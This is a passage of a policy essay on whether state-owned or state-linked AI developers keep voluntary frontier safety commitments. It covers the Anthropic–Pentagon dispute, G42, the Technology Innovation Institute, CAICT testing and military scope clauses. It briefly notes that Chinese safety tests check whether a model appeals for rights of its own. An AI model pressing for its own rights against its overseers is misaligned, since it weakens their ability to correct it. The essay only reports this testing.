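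The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

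Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The dispute came close to putting the test for state backing into practice, and Anthropic could do without the government's support. The contract's $200 million ceiling was about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue the company reported that month. The designation threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of the contract did, because it could have driven away other customers.

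A private company can therefore keep a restriction that its own government dislikes, at least where it has other customers and courts willing to hear its case. The Technology Innovation Institute would have neither protection in a dispute with Abu Dhabi's rulers. But in the American case the government pushed for fewer restrictions, and a government's leverage over a company makes a safety promise more credible only when the government wants the promise kept.

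### The case for a state owner

A state owner can order its developer to comply with a commitment. A private company's executives may have to persuade investors that a delay is worth the money, while the state-owned Technology Innovation Institute would need the agreement of a council that answers to the crown prince.

A state owner can also bear the revenue lost by holding back a model. China Mobile makes most of its money from phone and data services and would survive a year without a new language model. Google would too, though, so this advantage comes partly from having a rich owner of any kind.

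Finally, other governments can hold a state to account. They can raise a broken promise at a summit or withhold something the state wants, such as chips. They have less recourse in law, because the Seoul commitments create no legal duties between states, so a breach would embarrass a state without being unlawful. Even if the commitments were binding, international law usually makes a state responsible for the conduct of its own organs but not automatically for that of every company it owns. The Technology Innovation Institute, as part of a government council, might count as an organ, while China Mobile probably would not.

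A state might also care about harms that a private owner can ignore. Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer 100 and cause expected harm of 1,000, spread evenly over the world's population. A private owner who counts only profit releases the model. About 17% of the world's people live in China, so a Chinese state owner that also counts harm to its own citizens weighs 170 of harm against 100 of profit and holds the model back. An American state owner would count about 40 of harm, and an Emirati one little more than 1, so both would release it.

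If the Chinese government also thought the model's release would give the country a strategic advantage worth 100, its total gain would be 200 against 170 of harm, so it would release the model too. State ownership adds most to a commitment's credibility when the harm falls at home and the government has no military or industrial reason to hurry. For a small state that publishes open-weight models, almost all of the harm would fall abroad, so pressure from other governments matters more.

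### The case against a state owner

A government that owns an AI developer can order it to keep a safety commitment or excuse it from doing so. The government also writes the rules, appoints the inspectors and may itself be waiting to use the model. The developer's commitment therefore holds only as long as the government allows it, and outsiders may not learn when the government changes its mind.

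The Seoul text makes this problem worse because it relies on home governments to see what signatories keep from the public. A private company's home government is an outsider, but the Technology Innovation Institute's is also its owner, so the institute could follow the text without telling anyone independent.

National aims may also come first. STS forum describes the council above the institute as "advancing sovereign capability", and the institute's chief executive, Ray O. Johnson, told Computer Weekly that its research was meant to be "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". The Abu Dhabi Media Office reported that G42's board met in November 2025 to discuss, among other things, keeping its technology aligned with "national values, security requirements, and global best-practice governance". These aims need not conflict, but neither organisation has explained which would take priority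 if they did.

The best evidence that governments are lenient with themselves comes from outside AI. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The publicly owned facilities broke federal laws on clean air and safe drinking water more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. Most of the public owners were local governments overseen by state or federal regulators. In Abu Dhabi, the regulator and the owner can be the same government, which would presumably make enforcement even harder.

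### What state-linked signatories have done

Only two of the six state-linked signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed at Seoul and so promised to publish a safety framework. G42 published its framework in February 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute had not published one by December 2025, although Computer Weekly describes its work as including AI safety and evaluation.

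Two cases can't show whether state ownership matters. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework by then, so a random pair would include exactly one with a framework about half the time. The two cases do give a reason not to treat a government's involvement as decisive, because the same emirate backs both organisations and only one kept the promise.

The difference may be due to G42 having foreign partners with something at stake. Microsoft's president sits on G42's board, G42's chip supply depends on American approval, and Microsoft published its own framework in the same month. The institute has a joint laboratory with Nvidia but no foreign shareholders. This explanation fits both cases, but so would several others. For example, someone at G42 may simply have taken the deadline seriously.

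State-owned signatories look weaker on outside testing, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test models before release. None of the five state-owned signatories appears to have announced a similar arrangement with a tester outside its own government. But few private signatories far from the frontier have announced one either, and government testers have less reason to ask for early access to a weaker model.

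Anyone can test the institute's open-weight Falcon models after release. The US government tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025, without needing the company's permission. However, a test after release comes too late to stop people from downloading the model.

The state think tank CAICT is the obvious tester in China. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that CAICT has evaluated AI products as a third party since 2018. Its safety tests cover gender bias, violent content, "public order and morality" and, apparently, whether a model appeals for rights of its own. The survey suggests that companies take part largely because a good score helps them sell their products.

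CAICT is a third party in that it doesn't build the models, but it is part of the industry ministry, which also regulates telecoms. When CAICT tests a model from state-owned China Mobile, one part of the Chinese state is examining another. The testing could still work if the ministry wanted strict results, and CAICT may get access to a state-owned company more easily than to Alibaba. Outsiders would need to see results for both state-owned and private companies to know whether the testing works.

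### When a pledge becomes a rule

A different reason to take state-linked promises seriously is that China's earlier AI pledges were followed by binding rules. Singer traces the alliance's pledge and recommendations of 2019 and 2020 to working groups led by CAICT officials. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms then took effect in March 2022, and rules on deepfakes in January 2023.

On that precedent, the Chinese government may later enforce a promise that looks weak when companies sign it. The earlier sequence took roughly two to four years, so rules based on the December 2024 commitments would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 if they followed the same timetable. It is too early to say that the pattern has not repeated.

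This argument concerns the state as a regulator, not as an owner. The algorithm and deepfake rules applied to both private and state-owned companies, whether or not they had signed the pledge. New rules based on the 2024 text could likewise apply to Moonshot, which hasn't signed it. If regulation is what makes a Chinese company's commitment credible, state-owned China Mobile's commitment is no more credible than that of Tencent, a private company.

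The precedent also doesn't show whether companies kept the original pledge before it became law. The government chose to regulate recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which affect what people see and believe, and that has long been a priority for Beijing. It might be slower to turn a promise about biological weapons or loss of control into law, particularly since the 2024 text contains no threshold to enforce.

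### Models for governments and armed forces

A state may want a developer to build a model that no civilian will use. A commitment's scope clause determines whether the commitment covers that model.

| Text | Scope | Models for governments or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments (July version) | "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | No exemption, but the promised reports cover only "public releases" |
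| Seoul commitments | Models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | No exemption |
| China commitments | "the entire AI development and deployment life cycle" | No mention |
| EU code | Follows the AI Act, which excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Largely outside if military use is the only use |
| 2026 White House accord | Frontier models in training and deployment | No exemption in the published accounts |

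The New Delhi commitments don't concern severe risk, so the question hardly arises for them.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers only exclusively military use, so the Act still applies if Mistral sells the same general-purpose model to businesses and to the French army. The Act probably wouldn't cover a model that a company trained only for an army. State ownership doesn't exempt a developer, since the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

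A signatory to the Seoul text might train a frontier model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities for an intelligence agency, even though the company's own framework may treat that ability as an intolerable risk. The company could argue that the risk is acceptable because only the agency will use the model, and that publishing its tests would help attackers. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they mean that nobody outside the company and the government can check whether the company kept its promise.

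State research laboratories are another gap. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a developer of large models, and reports that Peng Cheng Lab has helped train advanced Chinese models and has close links to the military. The first 17 signatories of the China commitments are all companies, so they include neither of these laboratories nor the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. A Chinese state laboratory comparable to the Technology Innovation Institute could therefore train a powerful model without having made these commitments.

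Private signatories have been moving closer to military work too. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. The change did not conflict with its Seoul commitments, which required companies to manage severe risks but did not rule out military customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. The company said these models had gone through the same safety testing as its others, but the public cannot check this because only people working in classified settings can use them.
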